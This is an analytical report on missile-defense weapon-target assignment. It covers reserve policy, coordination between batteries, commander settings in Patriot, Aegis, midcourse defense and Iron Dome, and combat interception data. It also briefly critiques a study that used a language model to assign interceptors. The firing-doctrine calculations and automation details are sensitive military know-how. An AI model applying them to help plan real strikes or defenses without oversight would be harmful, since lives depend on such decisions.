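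Planners can include the uncertainty in the calculation. When the attack plan is unknown, Norkin lists possible attacks, gives each a probability and minimizes the average loss. In *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, Park and El-Amine (2023) developed three models for uncertain information about targets, based on the average case, the worst case and regret, which is the gap between a plan's result and the best result possible in hindsight. They showed that the average-case and worst-case models can be rewritten as problems without uncertainty.

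The choice among these criteria can matter more than the algorithm. Suppose the three values of p in the table are equally likely and the commander has to pick one of the three plans. Firing two interceptors at every threat saves the most places on average, 5.0 compared with 4.8 and 3.7. It also has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than about two places short of the best plan. But the plan with the best result in the worst case, p = 0.5, gives up six of the ten places before the raid begins. If the interceptors then work 90 percent of the time, that plan saves four places, while firing two at every threat would have saved nine.

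## Saving interceptors for later attacks and coordinating several batteries

Manne's formula puts no value on an unfired interceptor, so a defense that follows it may have none left if the enemy attacks again. In the *dynamic* version of weapon-target assignment, the defense also decides how many interceptors to keep.

The *state* is the interceptors that remain, the threats in view and the time left. Based on the state, the defense makes a *decision* about what to fire at each threat. Chance then determines the *outcome*, meaning which shots hit and whether new threats appear. This produces a new state, and the defense decides again. The best decision minimizes the loss from threats that get through now plus the average loss from threats that get through later, given the interceptors left over.

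### What a saved interceptor is worth

Suppose a defense has two interceptors with p = 0.7 and faces one threat. With probability q, an equally valuable threat will arrive later, before the defense can reload. There is no time for a second shot at the first threat.

- If the defense fires both interceptors now, the first threat gets through with probability 0.09 and the later one, if it comes, always does. The average loss is 0.09 + q.
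- If it fires one and keeps one, each threat gets through with probability 0.3. The average loss is 0.3 + 0.3q.

Suppose a defense has two interceptors, each with an independent probability p of destroying a threat, and a second threat will follow the first with probability q. If both threats would do equal damage, saving one interceptor is better than firing both at the first threat when q is greater than 1 − p. The threshold is 0.3 at p = 0.7, and it falls as interceptors improve. At p = 0.9, any chance of a second threat above 10 percent justifies saving one, because a second shot at the first threat raises the probability of destroying it only from 90 to 99 percent. If the later threat would do three times as much damage as the first, the threshold at p = 0.7 falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

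With more interceptors and more possible threats, the defense can work backward from the end, as in the shoot-look-shoot calculations. Let L(m, t) be the average number of leakers still to come when m interceptors are left and t more threats are possible, each arriving with probability q. With no more threats possible, L is zero. Otherwise,

L(m, t) = q × min over u of [(1 − p)^u + L(m − u, t − 1)] + (1 − q) × L(m, t − 1)

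where u is the number of interceptors fired at the next threat if it arrives.

In this example, p = 0.7, q = 0.5, one threat is in view, two more are possible, and the defense has four interceptors. The table shows how much each additional interceptor lowers the average number of leakers if the defense fires it now or keeps it.

| | Fired at the threat in view | Kept for later |
|---|---|---|
| First interceptor | 0.70 | 0.53 |
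| Second interceptor | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Third interceptor | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fourth interceptor | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The four largest numbers are 0.70, 0.53, 0.23 and 0.21, so the defense should fire two interceptors and keep two. This is the greedy rule again, with future attacks treated as one more threat. With only three interceptors, the defense should fire one and keep two.

| Plan for four interceptors | Average number of leakers |
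|---|---|
| Fire all four now | 1.01 |
| Fire one at every threat | 0.60 |
| Fire two at every threat until none are left | 0.41 |
| Best plan | 0.34 |

Firing two interceptors at every threat gets most of the benefit of the best plan and is simple enough for any crew to follow. The best plan does better by adjusting to what happens. It calls for firing two interceptors at the current threat, but if a second threat arrives while a third is still possible, it calls for firing only one at the second.

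Norkin's version of the static problem applies a fixed penalty for each interceptor fired. The dynamic calculation supplies that penalty, which is in effect the right-hand column of the first table. The appropriate penalty rises as the stock shrinks and falls as the danger of further attacks passes.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

That example needed only two numbers to describe the state, the stock and the possible threats left. A defense with several types of interceptor needs many more. If it starts with ten interceptors of each of five types, it can have 11^5, or about 161,000, different stocks left. With 20 threats in view, there are also about a million combinations of survivors, so the total is about 1.7 × 10^11 states before counting any later threats. With a full stock, the defense can divide its interceptors among the 20 threats and the reserve in about 10^37 ways, and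 the calculation has to average over the possible results of each.

The state in a real engagement also includes interceptors already in flight, which may destroy some of the threats that the software is about to assign. *Weapon-Target Assignment for Air Defense of Naval Forces* (Arslan, 2024) adds the sectors that a ship's own structure blocks, the time a weapon needs to switch from one threat to the next, and the ship's maneuvers.

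The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s for stopping a Soviet missile attack, faced this problem with very large numbers. In *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager*, Metler, Preston and Hofmann (1990) planned for 100,000 objects in space and 10,000 weapons. They rejected dynamic programming because even relatively small problems had too many states, and broke the task into pieces instead.

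The software groups objects into swarms if they travel together toward the same area, and groups weapons the same way. It assigns weapon swarms to object swarms over several time periods, but matches individual shots to individual objects only for the next few moments. It also chooses which places to defend. One method for this, "King-of-the-Hill," starts by defending every place. It then drops the place that saves the least value per shot, reassigns the shots, and repeats until the total value saved stops rising. In tests with about 1,000 objects and 180 places, the total sometimes dipped and then rose again, so the search continued until the total had fallen to 90 percent of the best found so far. The software assigns shots with a greedy rule, then tries to improve the plan by moving or swapping them.

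Metler and colleagues assumed that the defense knows how many objects are coming and where each is headed. Their algorithms were given limits on the total number of shots and on the shots in each period. The algorithms therefore only allocated the shots they were allowed, and a person or another system had to decide how many to hold back.

### Estimating the reserve

Kline's dissertation calculates how many interceptors of each type to keep for a second wave of threats. The defense sees the first wave but knows only the odds of what the second will contain.

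CAVE estimates the "kept for later" column of the earlier table by simulation. It starts with rough values for each type of interceptor and assigns interceptors to the first wave, treating the future as a dummy threat. It then generates a random second wave and calculates how much better the defense would do with one more interceptor of each type, and how much worse with one fewer. It uses those differences to adjust the values, and repeats the process until they settle. This is a form of *approximate dynamic programming*, which replaces the exact value of every future state with an estimate that is quick to calculate.

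Kline compared CAVE with a simple rule that fires one interceptor at each threat in the first wave and keeps the rest. The small tests covered 11 settings, each with four to eight interceptors, three to five threats in the first wave and 30 random cases. An exact program could find the best plan in these tests. By Kline's measure, CAVE's plans averaged 92.7 percent of optimal and the simple rule's about 88 percent. CAVE did about 4 percent worse than the simple rule in one setting.

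Exact solutions were impractical even for small problems. With eight interceptors of three types, four threats in the first wave and two to four in the second, the exact program had not finished after four weeks, while CAVE took less than 20 seconds.

In 33 larger settings, Kline compared CAVE only with the simple rule, using 10,000 random second waves in each. CAVE did significantly better in 28 settings, but the median gain was only about 2 percent.

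| Threats now | Threats later | Interceptors | Kept by the simple rule | CAVE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 to 18 | 16 | 2 | 18.5% |
| 18 | 17 to 23 | 21 | 3 | 17.1% |
| 20 | 12 to 20 | 13 | 0 | 12.4% |
| 17 | 14 to 24 | 33 | 16 | None |
| 18 | 7 to 10 | 27 | 9 | None |

The simple rule works well when it happens to leave roughly enough interceptors for the second wave, but it fails when the first wave uses up nearly all of them. Calculating the reserve therefore helps most when interceptors are scarce, while a defense with plenty can manage with a rule of thumb.

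The larger cases took between 10 and 101 seconds, and about half took longer than the 31 seconds available in the earlier example of a launch order. A unit could avoid this delay by calculating the values before the attack and storing them, since they depend on the forecast of later waves more than on the exact threats in view.

The forecast is the weak point. Kline drew the test waves from the same probabilities that CAVE had used to set its values, so the tests don't show how the method performs when the forecast is wrong. The four-interceptor example gives an idea of how much an error matters. If planners think each later threat has a 10 percent chance of arriving, the best plan is to fire three interceptors now and keep one. If the chance is really 50 percent, that plan lets through 0.50 threats on average, about one and a half times the best plan's 0.34. If planners instead assume 50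 percent and the chance is really 10 percent, their plan lets through 0.13 threats instead of 0.09.

An enemy can also choose its attack after learning how the defense behaves. It has reason to put everything into the first wave if the defense is known to save many interceptors for later, but if the defense saves few, the enemy can draw its fire with a first wave of cheap weapons.

### Learned assignment and language models

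*Reinforcement learning* extends this use of simulation. A program runs through many simulated attacks and learns to favor the choices that led to smaller losses, without anyone writing out the value of each state. Its choices are still tuned to the simulated attacks, so a wrong forecast does the same kind of damage as in the example above. The error may be harder to notice, because the forecast no longer appears as a number that a commander can question.

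Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, attribute the limited use of reinforcement learning in safety-critical missions to its need for large amounts of training data and the difficulty of interpreting its results. They tried a large language model instead. At regular intervals, their simulation sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distance and closing speed for every pairing of interceptor and threat, the time until each threat reached its target, and the priority of each threat and defended place. The model returned a list that matched interceptors to threats. Other software checked the list, queried the model again if the list was malformed, and switched to a conventional algorithm after repeated failures.

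The test used a single two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors, ten threats and three defended places. The interceptors were already in the air, and the threats flew straight. The interceptors destroyed all ten threats, and conventional algorithms did about as well.

This is weak evidence that a language model can do the job. In the procedure described, a conventional algorithm computes the first assignment, and the prompt tells the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A model that copied its input would have followed that instruction perfectly. Ten interceptors were also enough for the ten threats in the scenario, so even a poor plan was unlikely to fail.

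The test also does not cover the dynamic problem as Kline posed it. The prompt required the model to assign every interceptor to exactly one threat, so it could not hold any back, and there was no second wave to save them for.

Autenrieb and Ostermann count it as an advantage that nobody has to set weights for distance, speed and priority. But they prompt the model to prefer short distances, high closing speeds and urgent threats, and to put important places first. The model still has to trade off these preferences, and nobody has written down how it does so. Each answer took one to two seconds, which is acceptable in an engagement of nearly five minutes like this one but would be a larger burden on a Patriot crew with two minutes in all.

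Kline's results and those of Autenrieb and Ostermann come entirely from simulation. Moving from there to a fielded system is a large step, because the simulations gave the algorithms a correct list of the threats. Research on coordination between batteries shows what happens when that list is wrong.

### Two batteries and one missile

Suppose two batteries each have one interceptor with kill probability p = 0.7, and two equally important threats arrive. If the batteries take one threat each, 0.6 threats get through on average. If each picks a threat at random, they choose the same one half the time, and the average rises to 0.85. If both follow the same priority list without communicating, they always choose the same one, and the average is 1.09. Giving every battery the same doctrine can therefore let more threats through unless the batteries also have a way to divide the threats between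 them.

Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002), in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*, measured this in a more detailed simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Four Navy ships faced 20 ballistic missiles that landed within ten seconds of each other. Each ship could usually engage five missiles at a time, which gave the ships just enough capacity, so almost every duplicate engagement left another missile unengaged. Ships could not always substitute for one another, because each missile was within reach of at most three ships and four missiles were within reach of only one. There was no time for a second salvo.

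They compared four schemes, with 100 simulated runs of each:

- In *free fire*, each ship chooses for itself.
- In the *sectored* scheme, planners assign each defended place to one ship beforehand, and a ship engages only missiles aimed at its own places.
- In *first launch*, a ship that fires announces it, and the others drop any plans to engage the same missile.
- In a *distributed engagement decision*, the ships exchange lists of the shots they could take before anyone fires. Each ship's computer then runs the same algorithm on the same lists, so all of them should arrive at the same assignment.

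The distributed algorithm starts with every possible shot and eliminates the less desirable ones in a fixed order. It first removes shots that leave too little time to coordinate, then shots by ships that are already at capacity or short of interceptors. It then favors ships with lighter loads, shots that leave time for another try, ships with larger stocks, and shots with shorter flight times. Spreading the load keeps some capacity free for a later missile that only one ship can reach, and it requires no probability calculations.

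In the first set of runs, the ships had perfect tracks, unlimited communications and interceptors that never failed. The second set used realistic radars, data links and interceptors.

| Scheme | Missiles nobody engaged, perfect information | Missiles nobody engaged, realistic information |
|---|---|---|
| Free fire | Nearly always 4 or 5 | Similar, sometimes 3 |
| Sectored | Mostly 6, sometimes 5 | Mostly 5 or 6, sometimes 4 |
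| First launch | Fewer than free fire | Slightly more than with perfect information |
| Distributed decision | Almost none | Clearly more than with perfect information, but still the fewest |

The sectored scheme produced no duplicate engagements but left the most missiles unengaged. Nine missiles were aimed at places assigned to one ship, which could handle only five or six, while another ship had no targets of its own and was not allowed to help.

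Under first launch, the ship farthest from the interception point often takes the shot, because its interceptor has the longest flight and so has to be fired earliest. That ship may use up its capacity on missiles that others could have engaged. Two ships that have to launch at nearly the same moment will also both fire before either receives the other's announcement.

Under realistic conditions, the main problem was an inaccurate shared picture of the sky. The ships often gave one object several track numbers, and the software treated each number as a separate missile. This caused 96 percent of the duplicates under first launch and 88 percent under the distributed decision. About one time in six, a ship never detected a missile that planners had expected it to see. Only one of the 400 realistic runs ended with no leakers, and it used the distributed scheme.

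A better picture of the sky would therefore have helped more than a better algorithm. Moskowitz and colleagues studied one scenario with one type of ship, and data links have improved since 2002, so the exact numbers may not apply to other scenarios or to current ships. But in any scenario, ships can only divide up the missiles if they agree on which missile is which.

*Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework* (Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues, 2002) lists the schemes American forces were using or planning at the time. The Navy's network for sharing radar data used first launch against aircraft and cruise missiles. Within a Patriot battalion, one command post collected estimates from the batteries and recommended which should fire. To coordinate Patriot with THAAD, engineers had proposed that one system query whether the other would engage and adjust its own salvo accordingly.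 A design for the distributed decision existed for the Navy's ballistic missile defense, but the Navy had not implemented it.

A central command post avoids the risk that batteries reach different answers, but the defense then depends on one site and its communications. Shafer and colleagues wanted any scheme to let a battery that loses contact go back to fighting on its own. The battery can then keep firing, but this brings back the duplicate shots that come with free fire.

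Newer algorithms try to get the benefits of a distributed decision with less communication. In *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), each unit calculates how much every possible shot by its own interceptors would improve the current plan. The units exchange these figures as bids, and each unit sorts all the bids into one list, largest first. It accepts the top bid, deletes all others that involve the same interceptor or threat, and repeats this with the next remaining bid. Because the accepted bids involve different threats, their total gain is exactly the sum of their individual gains, so the units can accept many bids in one round of messages. They can use the next round to add second shots or make changes.

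Mammadov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random problems with up to 30 threats and 15 units, each with up to ten weapons. Two older algorithms usually needed three to six rounds of messages to come close to the result the new one reached in one round. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the new algorithm came very close to the best plan within one or two rounds. One of the older algorithms can assign only one weapon to each threat, which they acknowledge puts it at a disadvantage.

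The algorithm can still get stuck like the greedy rule. If interceptors A and B from the earlier example belong to different batteries, A's winning bid for threat 1 deletes B's bid for it. Reaching the best plan then requires swapping both interceptors at once. Moving either one alone makes the plan worse, so no later round produces a bid that would fix it.

Mammadov and colleagues leave the dynamic problem to future work, but their formula includes a cost for each weapon fired. A planner could set that cost to the value of keeping the interceptor, and the batteries would hold some back. The algorithm's other requirements may be harder to meet in combat. Each unit waits for all the others' bids before deciding, so one lost message can delay everyone. The units must also use the same label for each threat. If one missile has two labels, as often happened in the Johns Hopkins simulation, the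 algorithm accepts a bid on each label, and two batteries fire at the missile.

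## What commanders set in advance in four fielded systems

The research algorithms take value weights and kill probabilities as inputs. A Patriot crew instead fills in numbered forms on a screen, and these forms omit some of the most important numbers. Public sources describe these settings in detail for Patriot but much less fully for the Navy's Aegis, the midcourse system and Israel's Iron Dome.

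### Patriot

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), which the Army cleared for public release in 1994, goes through the forms one by one. It describes a system built to shoot down aircraft; Patriot first destroyed a ballistic missile in combat four years later. The Army has since rewritten the software several times, so the exact limits may have changed, but the order of the steps still matches the short description in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026).

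The battalion's command post enters the settings that all its batteries share and sends them by data link. Each battery adds details of its own site, such as the radar's position and the hills that block its beam.

**Defended places.** A battery can store 16 places, with six active at a time. Each has a center point, a radius and a priority from 1 to 8, and several places can share a priority. The software uses priorities only to rank places. In the manual's example, a place with priority 2 is more important than one with priority 6, but not three times as important, and changing the 6 to a 3 would make no difference. A commander therefore can't specify that one airfield is worth three depots, which is the kind of judgment Manne's formula requires. The battery defends its own position only if someone enters it as a place.

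**Zones.** Commanders set a *weapons control status* for the whole area a battery covers, and can set a different status for zones within it. The manual suggests weapons hold, the strictest status, for places where friendly aircraft refuel or patrol. The default is weapons tight. The table shows which aircraft the software may engage without an order from the crew.

| Label on the aircraft | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
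|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No, but an operator can | Yes | Yes |

**Identification.** The software labels each aircraft using a points system. It adds points for friendly signs and subtracts them for hostile ones, based on the aircraft's location and speed, whether it jams the radar, and how it answers an electronic query. The crew draws the safe corridors and forbidden areas and picks one of three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension or war. It can't change the values, which are classified. Operators can override most labels, but the software labels any aircraft a friend if it gives a valid reply to the encrypted query.

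With these settings in place, the software ranks the threats. For each one it calculates how long the battery can still wait before launching, which is the time the threat needs to reach the defended place minus the interceptor's flight time. Threats to the most important places come first. Among threats to places of equal priority, those with less than ten seconds left lead, then those with the shortest interceptor flight, and last those that the battery can no longer stop in time. The software checks the order every second. Five hypothetical threats would line up like this:

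| Position | Priority of the place | Seconds left to launch | Interceptor's flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 10 seconds |

The fifth threat needs an interceptor within four seconds, but it ranks behind one that can wait 40 seconds and one that will reach its target regardless. The ranking matters little while the battery can handle every threat at once, and the software may skip a threat it can't engage immediately. The ranking matters more when the radar is too busy to guide another missile, because the software then delays the launch and cancels the engagement if the delay would run past the last useful moment.

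**When to fire.** The software waits until the interception would fall inside a region where the estimated kill probability is acceptable. Commanders can move the edge of that region in or out by a set number of kilometers. Moving it out by 20 kilometers gains 80 seconds against an aircraft flying at 250 meters a second, which may be enough time to check the result of the first shot and fire again. It also makes the first shot less likely to succeed.

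**How many to fire.** The battalion's engagement order includes a method of fire, and the manual's alert messages use abbreviations for salvo, ripple and shoot-look-shoot. A battery can use a different method from the one ordered, but this alerts the battalion's operator.

Commanders can also enter *missile cutoffs*, which stop the software from firing automatically when the stock gets too low. The cutoff depends on the priority of the threatened place. For example, a battery might stop engaging threats to priority 5 places once it has 12 missiles left and keep those for priority 1. This is a crude version of the reserve in the dynamic assignment problem, because it assigns no value to a saved interceptor and can't account for how many more threats are likely to come. A single cutoff for every priority would make little sense, because the last missiles would stay in their launchers while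 threats got through.

The most important choice of missile comes when crews load the launchers. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a handbook from October 2000, a launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or 16 PAC-3s. A battery with eight launchers could thus have 32 PAC-2s, 128 PAC-3s, or a mix such as 16 PAC-2s and 64 PAC-3s. The handbook adds that the software sets the PAC-2's fuze according to the mission selected for the missile, since ballistic missiles and aircraft call for different timing. The software also picks which launcher fires. For a very close interception, it uses the one pointing most directly at the target. Otherwise it follows a policy entered beforehand, either drawing on all launchers evenly or emptying them one at a time.

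The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997) advises commanders, as a rule of thumb, to keep at least four PAC-2 missiles per battery for self-defense in case the enemy attacks in more than one wave, and to spread the PAC-2s over several launchers so that losing one launcher means losing fewer missiles. It recommends that two-thirds or more of the batteries search for ballistic missiles if the mission is to protect particular places, though a third or fewer may be enough to defend a wide area.

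Crews can also mix missile types against one threat. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* describes an August 2012 test in which a unit intercepted a ballistic missile with a ripple of one improved PAC-2 and one PAC-3. DOT&E reported another mixed ripple engagement by Patriot in November 2015. Mixing types gives some protection against a defect shared by all missiles of one type. Suppose each type has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that makes all its missiles miss, and each missile otherwise has a kill probability of 0.7. Two interceptors of the same type would let 13.6 percent of threats through, and one of each type would let 11.2 percent through.

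**After the shot.** When the interceptor should have reached the threat and its radio link has gone dead, the software marks a probable kill. Operators can mark a confirmed kill or a miss, but under the 1987 manual they should do so only with definite information. If the outcome is still unconfirmed after a set delay, the software classifies the threat as alive and considers it for another shot. This default favors missed kills (treating a destroyed threat as alive) over false kills (treating a live threat as destroyed), as the Defense Science Board's task force said defenders generally do.

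In semi-automatic mode, an operator presses a button to order a launch against each threat, normally following the software's ranking. In automatic mode, the software works down the ranking itself. Commanders can set an override time of 0 to 30 seconds, during which a threat stays on the operators' screens before the software may fire at it. A setting of 30 would use up 30 of the 31 seconds available in the earlier ballistic missile example, and a setting of 0 might leave operators no time to react. The battalion can also have an operator select a threat and let the software decide when to launch, with no further action from the operator.

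The U.S. Army has reversed its advice on these modes. In 1987 it preferred the automatic mode because it expected future conflicts to be intense. The 1997 manual told units to use that mode against ballistic missiles because crews would have little time to decide. Patriot still has the automatic mode, but in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet.

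That statement is one sentence in a list credited to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance and the defense publisher Janes. It doesn't include the date of the change or whether the Army would make an exception for a large ballistic missile raid, the case the 1997 manual addressed. It also covers only the U.S. Army, and Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and other Patriot owners may have chosen differently.

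In the 1987 design, the software applies the missile cutoffs only when it fires automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve firings and also remember, during a raid, how many missiles to keep for which places. If that is still so, giving up the automatic mode has moved part of the Army's reserve policy from a form that officers fill in beforehand to an operator with little time to think. Training is then critical, and after the 2012 tests DOT&E judged it inadequate for complex engagements. Many of the unit's experienced operators had left for deploying units before the test.

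### Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on U.S. Navy cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's main radar to its interceptors, guns and jammers. Crews control its automatic behavior with if-then rules called *doctrine statements*. A hypothetical statement is: if a track doesn't answer as a friend, comes from the north, flies below 100 meters and faster than 250 meters a second, and is within 20 kilometers, then engage it with this missile. The crew can write several statements in advance for different situations and switch them on and off as the ship moves from a crowded strait to open water.

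The Navy's specification for ship combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, shows that entering doctrine by hand is a standard function. Each manual must explain how the crew does this to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats." It must also cover manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of pairing threats with weapons.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training center for his book *Army of None* (2018). He describes four settings:

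| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the threat and displays it | Carries out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Handles part of the engagement | Orders the launch |
| Auto SM | Handles most of the engagement | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | Launches at anything that matches the doctrine statement | Can stop it |

The third mode's name is misleading because a person still controls the launch. Only Auto-Special matches what this report calls automatic mode. A crew can block every launch with a physical switch, regardless of the doctrine statements.

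The case for Auto-Special is strongest against sea-skimming missiles. A radar 15 meters above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 meters from about 25 kilometers away. The missile needs 84 seconds to reach the ship at 300 meters a second, and only 28 at 900 meters a second. The ship's interceptor has to fly out during that time, which leaves a crew facing the faster missile a few seconds for everything else.

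The Patriot officer ranks places on a priority list, and the software works out which threats endanger them. Whoever writes a doctrine statement instead describes the threat itself, by speed, height, direction and range. A narrow description may miss an unfamiliar missile, and a broad one may include a friendly jet that is flying low and fast with a broken transponder. Statements can also overlap, so the crew has to know what happens when one track matches two of them.

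Aegis crews' firing doctrine will probably get harder to write. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy reportedly plans to put PAC-3 interceptors on some Aegis destroyers, which will require changes to both the missile's and the ships' software. Lockheed Martin expects a first test on land in early 2027 and a usable capability in 2028. Crews will then have another interceptor to choose from, and their doctrine will have to specify when to use it.

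### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

Soldiers of the Army's 100th Missile Defense Brigade, most of them from the National Guard, operate the midcourse system from Colorado and Alaska. The system has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Software combines the sensor data and calculates which interceptors can reach an incoming warhead and when. People decide whether to launch, and the long flight of an intercontinental missile gives them time to decide.

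The main setting is the number of interceptors fired at each target. The firing doctrine is classified, but the usual public figure is four. At that rate, the stock would cover 11 warheads if no interceptors were fired at decoys and the commander kept none for a second attack. Some of those warheads could still get through. The table assumes that shots are independent and that the attack is just large enough to use the whole stock.

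| Interceptors per warhead | Warheads covered by 44 | Chance of stopping all, p = 0.5 | Chance of stopping all, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 3 | 14 | 15% | 68% |
| 4 | 11 | 49% | 91% |
| 5 | 8 | 78% | 98% |

If p is 0.5, which is about what the test record supports, a defense that fires four interceptors at each of 11 warheads has an about even chance of letting at least one through. Four per warhead makes sense as a standard against a handful of missiles, when there are plenty of interceptors, and a commander facing only five warheads could fire eight at each.

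The system has been tested firing more than one interceptor at a target only on a small scale. On March 25, 2019, the Missile Defense Agency launched a target resembling an intercontinental missile from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and fired two interceptors at it from California. The first destroyed the warhead. The agency said the second then examined the debris and remaining objects, found no other warhead, and hit the most dangerous object it could identify, as designed.

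The test showed that the second kill vehicle could find a target in the debris from the first hit, which addressed one of Wilkening's worries about salvos. It is weaker evidence on whether two interceptors are better than one, because the second never had to make up for a miss by the first. Two hits in two tries are compatible with any p from about 0.16 upward, at the same 95 percent confidence level as before. Nobody has tested four interceptors in flight, which would put twice the load on the ground system and create more debris.

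In 2024 the Missile Defense Agency chose Lockheed Martin to build the Next Generation Interceptor, and it planned to add 20 of them from about 2028, for a total of 64 interceptors. That would be enough to fire four at each of 16 warheads. Against 11 warheads, it would allow five or six shots at each, and at p = 0.5 the chance of stopping all 11 would rise from 49 to 81 percent. The new interceptor reportedly carries more than one kill vehicle, so the number of interceptors per warhead may be a poor measure of the number of shots.

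Golden Dome, the nationwide defense that the Pentagon plans to build from many existing and new systems, could change the practice more. If a lower layer caught some of the warheads that the midcourse system missed, a commander could fire fewer interceptors at each warhead in midcourse. The Congressional Research Service says Patriot has been mentioned as a possible component, but the Pentagon is not thought to have formally requested any Patriot units for it. No public plan sets out how many interceptors each layer would fire.

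### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome since 2011, mainly against unguided rockets. Its best-known setting is a map of the places to defend, such as towns. The radar tracks a rocket for a few seconds, and the software predicts where it will land. The system recommends or starts an engagement if the rocket is heading for a defended place, and lets it fall if it is heading for open ground. Public descriptions differ on how much an operator must do after the software marks a rocket as dangerous.

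In terms of Manne's formula, people have set the value weight of most rockets to zero. Suppose a battery has three launchers with 20 interceptors each, and 100 rockets arrive, 25 of them heading for towns. If it fires two interceptors at every rocket, it runs out after 30 rockets, of which on average only seven or eight were heading for towns. If it uses the map to fire only at the 25, two at each, it has ten left. No assignment algorithm in the research literature saves nearly as many interceptors, and the rule works without an estimate of kill probability.

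The difficult part is the edge of the map, because the predicted impact point has a margin of error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 250 meters and the town has a straight edge. A rocket with a predicted impact 250 meters outside the town has a 16 percent chance of landing inside it. At 500 meters the chance is 2.3 percent, and at 750 it is about 0.1 percent. Firing is worthwhile when

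p × (chance of landing in the town) × (average harm if it does) > cost of the interceptor

With p = 0.9 and harm worth 50 interceptors, the defense should fire if the chance of a hit on the town is above 2.2 percent, so it defends a strip about 500 meters wide around the town. If the harm were worth 200 interceptors, the strip would be about 635 meters wide. Doubling the prediction error would double the width. The width therefore depends more on how well the radar tracks than on how highly planners value the town, and tracking accuracy is easier to measure.

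The rule is of little use against missiles and drones that can turn late in flight. It also depends on a current map. If soldiers camp in a field, the software treats the field as open ground until someone marks it, just as a Patriot battery is undefended until someone enters its coordinates.

### What is classified, and whether any system runs an optimizer

The public record shows what kinds of settings people control, but seldom their values. The 1987 Patriot manual leaves the identification points, the length of the kill-assessment delay and the factors for choosing between batteries to a classified companion. Current kill probabilities for all four systems are secret, as are the doctrine statements Aegis ships use and the real number of interceptors per warhead in the midcourse system. The U.S. Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",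 and whether a given engagement met that requirement depends partly on these values.

Public sources also don't establish whether any of the four systems solves an assignment problem like those in the research literature. The best evidence is for Patriot, and it suggests that Patriot did not, at least in the 1980s. The software sorted threats by priority and time and handled them in that order. When several batteries could engage a threat, the battalion's computer compared them for that threat alone, considering how many missiles each had left, and chose a first and a second battery. It then told the others tracking the threat to hold their fire, which prevented most double shots.

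That procedure does not trade off one threat against another, so it can waste a versatile interceptor, as can the program in Barnes's Raytheon patent. An operator could avoid this by picking the second choice, but would have to notice the problem first.

Unlike an optimizer, a sorted list lets an operator see why one threat is above another, and a small change in a track seldom reshuffles the whole plan. With one type of missile and threats of similar difficulty, the list also loses little, because the greedy rule is then optimal. The argument for an optimizer is stronger now that a battery may hold several kinds of interceptor and the Army is buying the new Integrated Battle Command System, which lets launchers use data from other units' radars. More launchers can then reach each threat, so a poor pairing is easier to make. The Army has not published how the system chooses among launchers.

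## How many interceptors were fired per missile in combat

Commanders keep the numbers in their firing doctrine secret, so the best public evidence of how many interceptors crews fire at each threat comes from combat. That evidence is poor because governments usually announce how many missiles they shot down but seldom how many interceptors they used. The two counts therefore tend to come from different sources, and sometimes one is only an estimate based on assumed doctrine.

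| Case | Threats | Interceptors fired | Per threat | Result | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Gulf War, 1991 | Over 40 Scuds | 158 | 3 to 4 | Army: 70% stopped in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel. Critics: under 10% | Good count of shots, disputed result |
| Patriot, Al Udeid, June 2025 | 14 or 19 missiles, 13 reported shot down | No official figure, unofficially 30 to 50 | 2.3 to 3.8 per missile shot down | Most stopped | Weak on shots |
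| THAAD, defense of Israel, June 2025 | Up to 125 destroyed | Over 150 | At least 1.2 per missile destroyed | Unknown number of misses | Two separate sources |
| Gulf states, 28 February to 30 March 2026 | Nearly 1,200 ballistic missiles, 4,000 drones | At least 2,400 | About 2 per ballistic missile | Most stopped | The 2 may be an assumption |
| Patriot, Jordan, 8–9 September 2026 | 20 missiles | About 30, or 60 to 70 | 1.5, or 3 to 3.5 | 18 reported destroyed, aircraft damaged | Anonymous officials who disagree |
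| Patriot, Ukraine, 2023 to 2026 | Unknown | Up to about 600 | About 1, sometimes 2 | Few stopped when stocks run out | Officers' accounts and video |

### The 1991 dispute

Patriot's first combat use was in the Gulf War, against Iraq's modified Scud missiles. Crews fired 158 interceptors, on average about three at each Scud they engaged over Saudi Arabia and four over Israel. They fired some of the interceptors at debris or false tracks.

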